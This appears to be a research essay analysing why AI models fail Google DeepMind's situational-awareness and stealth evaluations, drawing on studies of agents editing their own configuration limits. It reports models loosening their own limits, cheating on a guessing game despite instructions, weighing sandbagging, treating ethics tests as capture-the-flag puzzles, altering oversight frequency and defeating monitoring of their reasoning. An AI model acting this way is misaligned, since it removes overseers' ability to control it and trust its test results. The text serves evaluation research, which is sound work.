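In the invented example, suppose the model has the 30 percent chance of good exploration skills, and that its skills are the same on every configuration task. After one failure, the evaluator should expect the model to fail a second task about 94 percent of the time if it has situational awareness and 98 percent of the time if it lacks it. Because a second failure is so likely either way, it raises the evaluator's confidence that the model lacks situational awareness from 57 percent to only 60 percent.

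The table extends this to all nine configuration tasks. Each entry gives the odds in favour of "no awareness", with the resulting probability for an evaluator who started at even odds.

| What the evaluator observes | Aware model has the skills with probability 30% | Aware model has the skills with probability 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 1.35 to 1 (57%) | 4.1 to 1 (80%) |
| Nine failures, wrongly treated as independent | 15 to 1 (94%) | About 350,000 to 1 (over 99.9%) |
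| Nine failures, with the same skills on every task | 1.9 to 1 (65%) | 26 to 1 (96%) |

An evaluator in the first column who treated the nine tasks as independent would be 94 percent confident when 65 percent is justified. The first failure or two nearly rule out a model that is both aware and skilled. The remaining possibilities, a model without situational awareness and an aware model that cannot search, fail almost equally often. Each further failure therefore shifts the odds by only about 3 percent, and that shift depends on an assumed gap between pass rates of 2 and 5 percent, which nobody has measured.

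If the roughly three distinct tests the reviewers count were independent, three failures in the first column would give odds of about 2.5 to 1, or 71 percent. Even that may be too high, since an agent that gives up easily or makes mistakes with its tools could also do badly at repairing a calculator or reading logs.

If one of the nine similar tasks contained a bug or put its configuration file somewhere absurd, the model's failures on the other eight would show that they did not depend on that mistake. The tasks also show whether a model that passes one can do the same with a different setting. However, they cannot show why a model fails all nine, because a weakness in searching would affect every one.

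### When the objection loses its force

The strength of the exploration objection depends heavily on how good the model is at ordinary technical work. A model that often gets lost in unfamiliar folders belongs near the first column of the table, and its failures reveal little about its knowledge of itself. If a model routinely finds and repairs bad settings in other people's software, it belongs nearer the second column. Poor tool use is then a much less convincing explanation for repeated failures, which become substantial evidence of another cause.

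Performance on ordinary coding tasks is only a rough guide to the right column. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a broken setting usually tells it that something is wrong with the software, and often where to look. In a configuration task, the agent has to decide for itself to start searching, so an agent that is excellent at following up bug reports could still rarely explore without one.

Even strong evidence of skill would not settle whether a failure shows a lack of awareness, because the calculation assumes that an agent which understands the problem and knows how to fix it will usually change the setting. If such an agent did so in only 20 percent of its attempts instead of 80, one failure would favour "no awareness" by only about 1.2 to 1, even if an aware agent were 95 percent likely to have the skills.

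## The case that models notice the constraint and leave it alone

An agent may find the setting that blocks its task, understand what it does and how to change it, and still leave it alone. It may think that it doesn't have permission, or that somebody chose the odd setting on purpose. It may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for instance to avoid looking dangerous. The agent gets the same score in each case, even though most developers would be glad to see a model worry about permission and alarmed to catch it sandbagging.

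### The broken calculator

Google DeepMind's published transcript from the faulty-tool task is a short excerpt of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about the broken calculator. The model has noticed that something is wrong and, under the label "Self-modification", considers whether to follow the tool's output or try to fix the tool. It notes that the prompt only says to use the calculator and doesn't ask for mathematically correct answers. It then reasons that in environments like this one an agent usually sticks with a strange tool, since it might be "a 'special' calculator required for the downstream verification".

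An agent that notices an odd calculator can sensibly guess that it should leave it alone. If an automatic checker used the same calculator to produce its answer key, an agent that repaired the tool would give correct answers that the checker marked wrong. Real software has many such oddities, and programmers learn to ask before fixing them.

The passage shows nearly everything the task is meant to detect. The model sees the fault, thinks of repairing it, and recognises that the repair would be a kind of self-modification. The published text stops before the model acts, so it doesn't show whether this run failed. But a model that followed this reasoning through would leave the calculator alone and fail because of an inference about its circumstances. Google DeepMind presents the passage as an example of the model's awareness that it was in a synthetic scenario, so this kind of awareness can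 lower a situational awareness score.

This is a single transcript, which the company chose to illustrate evaluation awareness, not to explain why runs fail. It shows that a model can reason this way, but not how often such reasoning makes a run fail.

### Why the evaluator records a failure

An agent that thinks carefully about the calculator and decides not to change it gets the same score as one that never notices the errors. This scoring is a fair measure of awareness only if any agent that understands the problem would fix it, and the calculator transcript is a good reason to doubt that.

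Barrett and colleagues argue that the tests record only actions, so they cannot separate a model that is unaware from one that is aware but chose not to act on it. This is clearly true of the scores, but less true of behaviour in general, which includes the files an agent opens and the reasoning it writes down. If an agent opens its configuration file, writes that the output cap is probably there to control costs, and hands in a short report, anyone who reads the transcript can distinguish that run from one in which the agent never opened the file.

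Google DeepMind rated 99.98 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85 percent as informative about the model's output. But it claims the reasoning is accurate only for tasks the model cannot do without reasoning, and leaving a file alone takes no reasoning. If an agent opens the file, writes nothing about it and moves on, the transcript doesn't show whether the agent recognized the constraint and chose not to edit it, or didn't recognize it. Researchers would need another method to find out, such as probing the model's internal activity.

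### Permission

The most direct evidence on permission comes from an experiment in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026). Hossain and Mahmud studied Dispach, a scaffold that gives every agent a tool for reading and changing its own configuration. They had seen an agent that was asked for a new file but had no permission to write to the user's home directory, so it added that directory to its own list of writable locations. The "approved directories" task seems to require something very similar.

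Hossain and Mahmud gave GPT-5.6 Luna eighteen requests. In six, the user described a goal, such as making the agent reachable from a laptop on the same wifi, that the agent could most easily achieve by loosening one of its own limits. In another six, the user named the change to the limit outright, and in the last six, the user asked for harmless changes. In every request, the user said that the agent could change its settings. Hossain and Mahmud then varied whether the agent's standing instructions prohibited loosening its limits, and how they worded the prohibition. The table shows how often the model saved a loosened limit.

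| Agent's instructions | Request describes a goal | Request names the change |
|---|---|---|
| No prohibition | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Forbid six settings by name | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Forbid six effects, naming no settings | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Both prohibitions | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |

Adding one instruction reduced the model's edits to its own configuration from 17 in 36 runs to none, with the same tool and requests. An evaluator who saw only the second result could easily have concluded that the model was unable to edit its configuration.

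The restraint also depended on wording. A prohibition worked when the request used words similar to the rule's, but had no effect when the request described the same change differently. A model that scores low because of such an instruction might score much higher after a small change of wording, so its low score would be poor support for an inability argument.

The numbers come from only six requests of each type, repeated several times, so they are less precise than the denominators suggest. A failure to carry out an edit could also be mistaken for restraint, even though the agent didn't have to search any folders in this experiment. With no prohibition in place, the model made the right change in only 21 of 36 attempts at harmless requests. It failed one of these requests in all 24 runs across the conditions, because it looked for a scheduling tool and ignored the schedule setting that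 the scaffold had shown it.

In the standard Max Tokens task, the agent has to decide for itself whether it may make the edit, and models may use different criteria. In its reasoning about the easier version, Gemini 3 Pro wrote of changing its own constraints "if permitted by the file system". It seems to have treated permission as a question of whether the computer would accept the change. Another model with the same knowledge and skill might base the decision on whether the operator would approve, and fail the standard version because it doesn't make the edit.

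### Do agents usually keep to limits?

Agents often keep to explicit limits. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless jobs and counted actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped when the prompt stated the authorised scope, but it overstepped in 17.1 percent of the same scenarios after the researchers removed that statement. The researchers think agents given an explicit boundary match its wording and stop working out for themselves where the boundary should be.

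Rules can also lower an agent's score on ordinary work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave four coding agents a file of rules and ran hidden tests on the code they wrote. The pass rate of OpenAI's Codex CLI fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent, while the other three agents' rates changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI passed every test when a neutral file replaced the rules, so it was able to write the code, and the content of the rules was probably responsible for the drop.

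Agents show less restraint in other studies. *SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorised extra actions on 19.51 percent of harmless tasks, across combinations of four coding agents and five models. The researchers designed their scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) also finds that coding agents change more than the user asked for, and attributes the differences between agents more to their tool interfaces than to the underlying models. If that holds for configuration tasks, some of the restraint or recklessness that evaluators see may come from the scaffold. For example, Google DeepMind's scaffold requires a plan check before every tool call, which could plausibly make a model more hesitant.

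Agents also rarely stop when they run into a restriction. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve agents on 89 command-line tasks while the operating system blocked some network connections, folders and privileges. They didn't tell the agents about the restrictions. Under the strictest policy, the agents' success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, although at least 82 of the tasks were still solvable. Some agents retried the blocked action, some looked for another route and some gave up. Most of the additional failed runs used up their time or ended with a wrong solution, and few stopped early.

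These agents had no way to lift the restrictions, so the experiment can't show whether they would have. It does make one version of the third reading less likely, in which the agent recognises a limit and stops out of respect for it. But an agent might respect the limit and still try hard to finish the job within it. On Max Tokens, that agent would produce truncated reports until it ran out of steps, as would an agent that didn't know what was wrong.

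### Sandbagging

A model that sandbags has to realise that it is being tested and that a high score could have consequences. If it fails a situational awareness test on purpose, the failure is therefore evidence that it has situational awareness, even though the score seems to show that it doesn't.

Barrett and colleagues make this point against the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argue that a model with even modest strategic awareness would have the means and the incentive to do badly on tests for that awareness, so the safety case assumes what it sets out to show. Many models probably have no hidden aims and therefore no such incentive, but the inability argument can't rely on this, since it is meant to hold whatever the model's goals are.

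Google DeepMind looked for sandbagging when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. It ran automated checks in every risk domain, and staff read transcripts from the misalignment and machine learning research tests. It found no sandbagging, though in a number of cases the model identified its environment as synthetic.

The company doesn't say how many transcripts its staff read, but even a small sample would help show whether sandbagging was the main cause of failure. If the model had written about underperforming on purpose in half of its failed runs, someone who read ten of those runs at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of missing it (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). Rare sandbagging is much harder to rule out. If the model had written about it in 2 percent of failed runs, someone who read fifty at random would have about a 36 percent chance of missing it (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

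Both calculations assume that the model writes down what it is doing, and there is some reason to think Gemini 3 Pro would. In a stealth test called "Classifier Evasion", the agent has ordinary tasks and a secret goal, and the evaluators stop it if its outputs look suspicious more than twice. After two strikes, the model wrote about whether to "sandbag" and finish only the ordinary tasks. It decided to go on because the prompt had called the secret goal important. The model was considering a tactical retreat, not planning to hide an ability from its developers. But it was open about what it was considering, and it might well be in other tests too.

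So for this model, sandbagging has the least support of the three reasons. The checks can't rule out that the model deliberately underperformed without writing about it, and they don't cover later models, which may be better at recognising tests.

### When Gemini takes a test for a puzzle

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team found in 2026 that Gemini sometimes behaves worse when it recognises a test than it otherwise would. It may treat a contrived environment as a puzzle in which it is supposed to reach the goal by unconventional means. Evaluators usually worry instead that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

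The team used three public sets of scenarios. ODCV-Bench has 40 environments in which the assignment conflicts with ethics, such as completing patient records before an audit when some of the data is missing. The team ran each environment five times in each of two variants, for 400 runs per model. They added 100 runs of a scenario in which an AI can avoid deletion by blackmailing an executive, and 60 runs of a guessing game called Secret Number. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged whether the agent had acted ethically. It also rated, from 0 to 5, how far the agent's reasoning treated the scenario as something other than what it was presented as. The team counted a rating of 2 or more as clear awareness and checked many ratings by hand.

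Gemini acted unethically almost as often in the runs with clear awareness as it did overall. Its behavior depended more on what kind of scenario it thought it was in. It misbehaved less when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more when it thought it was in a simulation or a test of its abilities. In its reasoning, it often called the scenario a "CTF" (capture the flag), a hacking contest where the goal is to break in. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused to act unethically in the same environments.

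Secret Number is the closest of the three to a configuration task. The agent has 15 queries to find a number between 1 and 1,024, and each "higher" or "lower" answer has a 30 percent chance of being false. With reliable answers, it could halve the range each time and finish in about 10 queries. An answer that is false 30 percent of the time carries only about 0.12 bits of information, so 15 of them provide fewer than 2 of the 10 bits needed. An agent that plays honestly will usually fail. An agent can also explore the computer, where it can find a setting that makes the answers reliable or open the file that contains the number.

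The prompt asks the agent to work in the intended spirit and not to cheat. Gemini often cheated anyway. It cheated somewhat less, but still frequently, when the prompt added that it was fine to give up. A model that cheats despite these instructions seems unlikely to leave an output cap alone out of respect for its operator when nobody has told it to. So concern about permission is probably not the main reason recent Gemini models fail the more harmless-looking tasks.

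The habit of treating assignments as puzzles could raise a model's scores on configuration tasks. A model with this habit will look for a trick and edit what it finds, with little regard for whether it should. It could pass Max Tokens because it has learned that impossible assignments in tests tend to have hidden solutions, even if it has little understanding of itself as a program that runs under limits.

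The same habit could lower the score on the faulty-tool task, where the model may assume the strange calculator is one of the puzzle's rules. A model that suspects "oversight frequency" is bait may refuse to change it. So two models with equal self-knowledge could get quite different scores if the tasks remind them of different kinds of tests.

The interpretability team says it has no causal evidence, so Gemini might settle on an action first and call the scenario a puzzle afterwards. The team thinks this is fairly unlikely because evaluators usually judge what a model does, not the reasons it gives. It also warns that a model that easily slips into puzzle-solving may do the same in real work that feels like a puzzle. A pass that comes from this habit is weak evidence of self-knowledge, but it does show that the model will sometimes remove a limit to get a job done.

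### What training in restraint would do to the scores

Developers have good reasons to train models to respect their operators' limits, but agents pass the configuration tasks by changing those limits without asking. Such training would probably lower some scores. For example, a hypothetical model that could complete a task 90 percent of the time, and was willing to make the edit in 80 percent of those cases, would pass 72 percent of the time. If training reduced its willingness to 10 percent, it would pass 9 percent of the time, although its situational awareness would be unchanged.

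A safety team would be seriously mistaken to treat the 9 percent pass rate as an inability. The model's restraint is good news, but the pass rate could return to 90 percent if an instruction permitted the model to change the constraint or an attacker persuaded it to.

Training models to obey could also raise their scores, because the assignment comes from the operator too. Hossain and Mahmud describe the edits made after goal-only requests as compliance rather than initiative, since the model was taking the shortest route to what the user wanted. A stronger tendency to finish assignments could make a model more likely to lift a cap that prevents it from finishing.

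Which effect is larger probably depends on the setting. If training worked as developers hope, models would leave their oversight alone but still fix an output cap that was obviously too low, so scores would fall on "oversight frequency" and stay about the same on Max Tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode doesn't fit that pattern, because it almost always solves both tasks. If "oversight frequency" is what it sounds like, this model is quite willing to interfere with its own oversight, at least in a test.

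## Evidence on whether agents fail to find information or fail to use it

An agent that never opens its configuration file may have looked in the wrong places, or it may have listed the right directory, seen the filename and moved on. Evaluators tend to call both poor exploration, but better file searching would fix only the first.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three agent benchmarks and recorded separately how often agents came across a solution and how often they acted on it. In most cases, the agents came across the solution but did not act on it.

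### Planting the solutions

In Terminal-Bench, agents do command-line jobs such as processing data or administering a system. In SWE-Bench Verified, they fix real problems that programmers have reported on GitHub. In AppWorld, they do everyday errands, such as managing email and calendars, in simulated apps. For the first two benchmarks, Engländer and colleagues put a script called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. For AppWorld, they added a command to the program through which the agent controls the apps, described in the help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

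The solutions are deliberately obvious, because an agent that ignores a file labelled as the solution is unlikely to pick up on anything subtler.

The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, and several versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained further. Each model attempted every task ten times. An attempt counted as a discovery if one of the agent's commands revealed the solution, for example by listing the directory. It counted as an interaction if a command referred to the solution, usually to read or run it. This measure of interaction is generous, since it includes attempts in which the agent reads the file but doesn't use it.

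To estimate how often an agent would succeed at least once in several tries, suppose that c of its n attempts at a task were successes. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. If an agent opened the solution in three of its ten attempts, the estimate for a single attempt is 30 percent, and for five attempts it is 1 − 21/252, or about 92 percent. The researchers average the result over all tasks, and use the same formula for discovery, interaction and passing.

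### How often agents found and used them

The table gives the single-attempt rates. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how often agents that did nothing with the solution had seen it.

| Benchmark | Model | Discovery | Interaction | Runs without interaction in which the agent had seen the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 57% |
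| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 59% |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 98% |
| SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 50% |
| SWE-Bench | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% | 93% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 97% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 100% |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 90% |

In most cases, then, searching was not the main problem. The clearest exception is GLM-4.7 on SWE-Bench, where it missed the file about as often as it saw and ignored it.

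The solutions also helped less than one might expect. The success rate of gpt-oss-120b rose from 44.5 to 55.9 percent on Terminal-Bench, but only from 45.9 to 46.9 percent on SWE-Bench and from 40.5 to 43.1 percent on AppWorld.

The discovery rates probably overstate how well the agents explore on their own. The AppWorld prompt told them to begin by opening the help text, which listed the solution command, so a discovery rate above 90 percent shows only that they followed the instruction. The Terminal-Bench prompt told them to explore the file system first. The standard Max Tokens task apparently gives no such hint, and the agent's settings may be outside its working directory, so agents would presumably miss a configuration file more often than they missed solution.sh.

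An agent that ignored the solution on one attempt sometimes interacted with it on another. Over ten attempts, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution at least once on 82.5 percent of Terminal-Bench tasks. If it had had the same 37 percent chance per attempt on every task, the figure would have been about 99 percent (1 − 0.63¹⁰), so there must be some tasks on which it rarely interacts with the solution. On AppWorld, the figure after ten attempts was only 5.3 percent.

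### What changed the rates

More reasoning greatly increased interaction on two of the benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the chance that gpt-oss-120b would interact with a solution it had seen rose from 18 percent with low reasoning effort to 37 percent with medium and 46 percent with high. On SWE-Bench, more reasoning raised discovery from 35.5 to 98.2 percent and interaction from 0.8 to 17.4 percent. On AppWorld, interaction stayed close to zero at every level.

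Engländer and colleagues gave some agents a dedicated file editor, of the kind most coding agents have, in addition to the command line, and these agents interacted with the solutions less often. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate fell from 17.4 to 11.3 percent in one scaffold and from 16.0 to 8.4 percent in another, although the agents still discovered nearly all the solutions. Those that did interact with the solution did so at about the same point, typically around step 15 without the editor and step 18 with it. So the editor seems to have stopped some agents from interacting with the solution, not just delayed them. The researchers suspect that an agent with a purpose-built tool uses it right away without first examining its surroundings.

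The same editor raised the agents' success rate in every comparison. Engländer and colleagues write that optimising for curiosity, their word for investigating unexpected but relevant information, consistently improves performance. That fits their results on prompts but not on tools. A developer who gave an agent a better editor could easily make it more useful while lowering its score on a configuration task.

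The wording of the prompt also affected how often the agent interacted with the solution. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b did so in 23 percent of Terminal-Bench runs. Telling it to explore first raised this to 29 percent, and adding encouragement to be curious or to reflect after each step raised it to 30 or 31 percent. The most effective prompt told the agent that it must investigate every file it had discovered before it started the task, which raised the rate to 37 percent.

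The main Terminal-Bench results used that last prompt, so the 37 percent in the table is the rate for an agent told to look at every file it found. The rate without that instruction, 23 percent, is the better guide to configuration tasks because it comes from conditions closer to theirs.

The researchers also compared versions of Command A that they had trained on different kinds of tasks. On AppWorld, the version trained on AppWorld tasks passed more often on a single attempt than the version trained on a broad range of command-line tasks (44.2 against 34.5 percent). But over ten attempts, it interacted with the solution on fewer tasks (26.9 against 41.5 percent). Training on similar tasks doesn't always reduce use of the solution, since a version trained on software repairs used the SWE-Bench solutions more often than the command-line version did (21.5 against 14.8 percent). The researchers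 attribute the reduction to narrow training in particular.

They offer a plausible explanation. Developers often train agents on recordings of successful runs, in which each command returns what the agent was looking for. A model trained this way may learn to fetch the information it expects and pay little attention to anything else. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment in which agents had no task and were free to explore. Many of them missed a lot of the important objects, places and states, apparently because training that rewards finished tasks encourages narrow behaviour. Engländer and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make agents use what they found, but none raised interaction.

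### Why the agents left the solutions alone

In one SWE-Bench test, gpt-oss-120b interacted with a file named SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7 percent of runs, slightly less often than when the file was named SOLUTION.sh. The filename therefore does not explain why the model rarely interacted with the file.

GLM-4.7 reviewed the agents' reasoning and actions in the three steps after each discovery, in runs where the agent never touched the solution. On SWE-Bench, the agent's reasoning didn't mention the solution in more than 96 percent of these runs. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention it in half of them, and in another 45 percent it mentioned the solution without planning to look at it. In one AppWorld run, the model listed "solution" among the available apps, between a note-taking app and the bill-splitting app Splitwise, and then moved on to the phone app.

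Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents proceed as if they had never seen the solution. This fairly describes the SWE-Bench results but is a little too strong for Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b often mentioned the solution file but did not treat it as important.

The agents were able to use a solution when it was pointed out to them. When the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b as it found the solution and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant, interaction rose from 37 to 53 percent. When they told it at the start to look for the solution file and run it, interaction reached 95 percent and the success rate reached 82 percent.

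### Finding a file and seeing that it matters

"Exploration skill" therefore covers at least two abilities: navigating to the relevant file and recognising that it is relevant to the problem. An agent can be good at navigation and poor at recognising relevance, as gpt-oss-120b was on SWE-Bench.

An agent can fail a configuration task even if it explores well enough to find the relevant file. Suppose it lists a directory containing config.json, doesn't open the file, and goes on producing truncated reports. It may have ignored the file because it never considered that it might be running under limits. The test is supposed to detect this gap in self-knowledge, so an evaluator who attributed the failure to poor exploration would be dismissing a real result.

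But the planted solutions also show that agents ignore files whose importance has nothing to do with self-knowledge. An agent can see why a file called solution.sh matters without knowing anything about itself. If it regularly overlooks such files, it may overlook its own settings through the same general inattention, and the failure is then weak evidence about how it understands itself. Counting how often agents open config.json can't distinguish inattention from poor self-understanding, although it can rule out navigation problems as the cause.

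The label "curiosity" also leaves open whether agents fail to find information or fail to use it. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) proposes reserving the word for systems that build a model of their environment, improve it as they go, and choose actions partly for what they will learn. An agent that opened every file because a prompt told it to would have a high interaction rate but would not count as curious by that standard.

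### Stronger models and hidden obstacles

The models in the experiment are no longer the strongest, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones. The closest study is *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents whose usual methods stop working. The researchers took command-line tasks that an agent had already solved and changed something the solution depended on, without telling the next agent. They kept the goal the same and checked that the altered task was still solvable.

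Some of their changes closely resemble the obstacles in configuration tasks, but the setting belongs to ordinary software rather than to the agent. In one task, a setting prevented Python's package installer from installing anything. In one run of this task, gpt-oss-120b read the installer's configuration, found the restriction, removed it and finished the job. In another run, the same model blamed the version of Python, never checked the configuration, and declared the repair complete.

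On the largest set of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1 to 53.4 percent after the changes. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0 to 74.5 percent, and gpt-oss-120b from 78.6 to 29.4 percent. All seven models encountered the altered part of the environment in more than 90 percent of their attempts.

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was wrong in about 80 percent of runs, but they differed more in what they did next. GPT-5.5 worked out the cause in 78.5 percent of all runs and found a way past the problem in 77.5 percent, compared with 55.3 and 47.1 percent for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 was also much more likely to repeat a method that had already failed.

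This comparison is a bit unfair to Grok-4.20, which ran without extended reasoning while GPT-5.5 ran at high effort. GPT-5.5 had also helped to create the tasks, and Singh and colleagues kept only those it solved at least once. The difference between the models could well be smaller under equal conditions. Still, the comparison shows that two agents can notice a problem equally often and get very different scores.

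Singh and colleagues also told the agents what had changed, without saying what to do about it. They measured the benefit as

recovered share = (P_disclosed − P_hidden) / (P_original − P_hidden)

where each P is the success rate on that version of the task. On average, disclosure recovered 71.7 percent of the lost performance, so most of the difficulty lay in identifying the change, and a smaller part in dealing with it once known. If configuration tasks work the same way, telling an agent that its output is capped should help it considerably, even if nobody tells it where the cap is.

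More reasoning usually helped here too. It raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate on the altered tasks from 22.2 to 35.3 percent, but Kimi K2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high effort.

In these tasks, a broken installer gives an error, which is a reason to investigate, while an agent can finish the planted-solution tasks without ever wondering about solution.sh. Max Tokens is more like the broken installer, because the agent's output keeps getting cut off. A strong model might therefore look for the cause of a blocked task even if it would not have looked into a helpful file.

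### Evidence that searching still matters

Some later studies attribute more failures to agents never obtaining the information. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked whether GPT-5-mini had the facts it needed when it made its mistake in ordinary failures, with nothing planted. In 30 failed AppWorld runs, it had never obtained them in 11 and had overlooked them in 10. In 30 failures on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the numbers were 8 and 20. Both problems are common, and the balance depends on the environment, but with only 30 runs from each, the exact proportions are unreliable.

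*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on jobs such as issuing a refund only after checking that a charge was a duplicate. Claude Opus 5 was right 97.7 percent of the time when it only had to judge whether a proposed action was justified, but it succeeded in 60.3 percent of cases at best when it had to gather the evidence itself and then take a single action. Agents often stopped investigating too early or acted before making the necessary checks. Once they had the evidence, they usually carried out a single action correctly.

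This result is compatible with what Engländer and colleagues found, although it looks like the reverse. In the refund case, the agent knows what kind of fact it needs and will recognise it on sight, whereas the solution files in the other study were unexpected. Agents seem fairly good at using information they went looking for, and much worse at using information they came across by chance. A configuration file could be either kind of information, depending on whether the agent already suspects its settings.

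The newest models still have this problem, at least in robotics. *RoboQuest* (2026) examined failures by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on tasks where a robot must find hidden information. The models could reliably carry out the physical actions when someone gave them that information, and most of their failures came from exploration and decision-making. Many of the facts they missed were in hiding places the robot never opened.

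Other agents find the information they need but don't use it. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), commands have scrambled names and agents must find out what each one does. The agents kept searching exhaustively even when the map they had made already showed the next step. The models tested include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this is one of the few results that bear directly on the model family Google DeepMind assesses.

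*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) describes a similar failure in a simple grid world. Agents solved none of the 105 episodes that required them to open a gate with a switch. In 38 of them, an agent stood on a working switch without working out that it could open the gate. In the other 67, no agent reached a working switch, so the paper's conclusion that navigation was not the obstacle holds only for the 38.

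### How far the result carries over to configuration tasks

Engländer and colleagues planted answers rather than settings. An agent can tell from the name solution.sh that the file is important, whereas config.json matters only to an agent that connects it with its truncated output. That would make agents less likely to open the configuration file, although being cut off repeatedly could make them more likely to open it by giving them a reason to look for the cause. The interaction rates are therefore poor predictions for configuration tasks, even for the same models. The finding that agents can see a file far more often than they act on it does carry over.

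An agent might also leave a solution unopened because using it looks like cheating. The reasoning that GLM-4.7 reviewed shows little sign of this. No agent suspected a trap, and agents stated a preference for their own approach in only 0.2 to 4.9 percent of the runs. Some may have avoided the file on principle without writing about it. The 95 percent interaction rate under direct instructions can't rule this out, because an instruction to run the file both draws attention to it and gives permission. The question about relevance is more informative, since it gave no permission and still raised interaction by 16 points.

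Newer models may be more willing to cheat. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every recent model tested looked for the answer when a coding task was hard enough, so the interaction rates from April may already be out of date. But those rates won't necessarily rise steadily with capability. The UK AI Security Institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tries to cheat on cybersecurity tests, and it thinks training techniques have a large influence, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If the solution-injection experiment were repeated today and produced much higher rates, that could mean models are more attentive, or only more willing to take shortcuts.

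## What the scores of successive Gemini models show

The studies of planted solutions and broken installers used other tasks and mostly other models. The main evidence on the eleven situational awareness challenges comes from the results Google DeepMind has released with its Gemini models since 2025. Scores have improved a lot but unevenly, and the unevenness is probably better evidence of why agents fail than the overall improvement is.

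### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro

The earliest model in the record is Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents, Google DeepMind concluded that the model reached neither of the two Instrumental Reasoning Levels, the company's misalignment thresholds at the time.

Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven challenges in November 2025. Google DeepMind reported that it made notable gains over the 2.5 models on "read logs" and "approved directories" and performed broadly the same on the rest. Across the situational awareness and stealth tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro "in many cases". It solved one of the four stealth challenges and did much worse than its predecessors on another, "oversight pattern". Google DeepMind decided that the model had not reached either level.

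The company ran these tests on an earlier, similar version of Gemini 3 Pro rather than the released one. This probably matters little, because the company found no material difference between the two versions in general capability tests. Some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, since each score comes from only 50 attempts.

In February 2026, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, in which the model reasons much more before it answers. It succeeded almost 100 percent of the time on "max tokens", "context size mod" and "oversight frequency", three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google DeepMind said the model stayed below the alert threshold because it was inconsistent on the other challenges. Its stealth was about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's.

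These two results are hard to combine into one count. If "solved" meant "solved consistently" in the Gemini 3 Pro report, that model's three challenges were all different from the three that Gemini 3.1 Pro mastered. Gemini 3.1 Pro might then have solved all six, or it might have become less reliable on the older three. "Inconsistent" could mean that the model passed some challenges and failed others, or that it passed the same challenge on only some attempts.

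### The Flash models, Argon and Carbon

In August 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash was stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro on situational awareness and similar on stealth. If the comparison was with Deep Think mode, Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no room to improve on its best three challenges, so most of the gain must have come from the other eight. The company added that the new model could tell when it was in a test but could not get around the test's restrictions. The model did not reach the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level, the threshold for a model that, without further safeguards, might significantly undermine human control.

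Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) bases the model's threshold assessment on the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash, because the company found no meaningful new capabilities in the relevant areas.

Google DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon was less reassuring. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the tracked level in its chapter on loss of control. In the executive summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, the company writes that it cannot rule out that the model, without mitigations, is approaching this level. "Approaching" is weaker than "reaching", but the company had said that Gemini 3.7 Flash did not reach the level.

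The level combines situational awareness and stealth, so the decision does not show that situational awareness alone improved. Mowshowitz reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did. Argon can also often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, although this hurts its performance on hard tasks. Either finding could have contributed to the decision.

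| Model | Date | Situational awareness result | Threshold decision |
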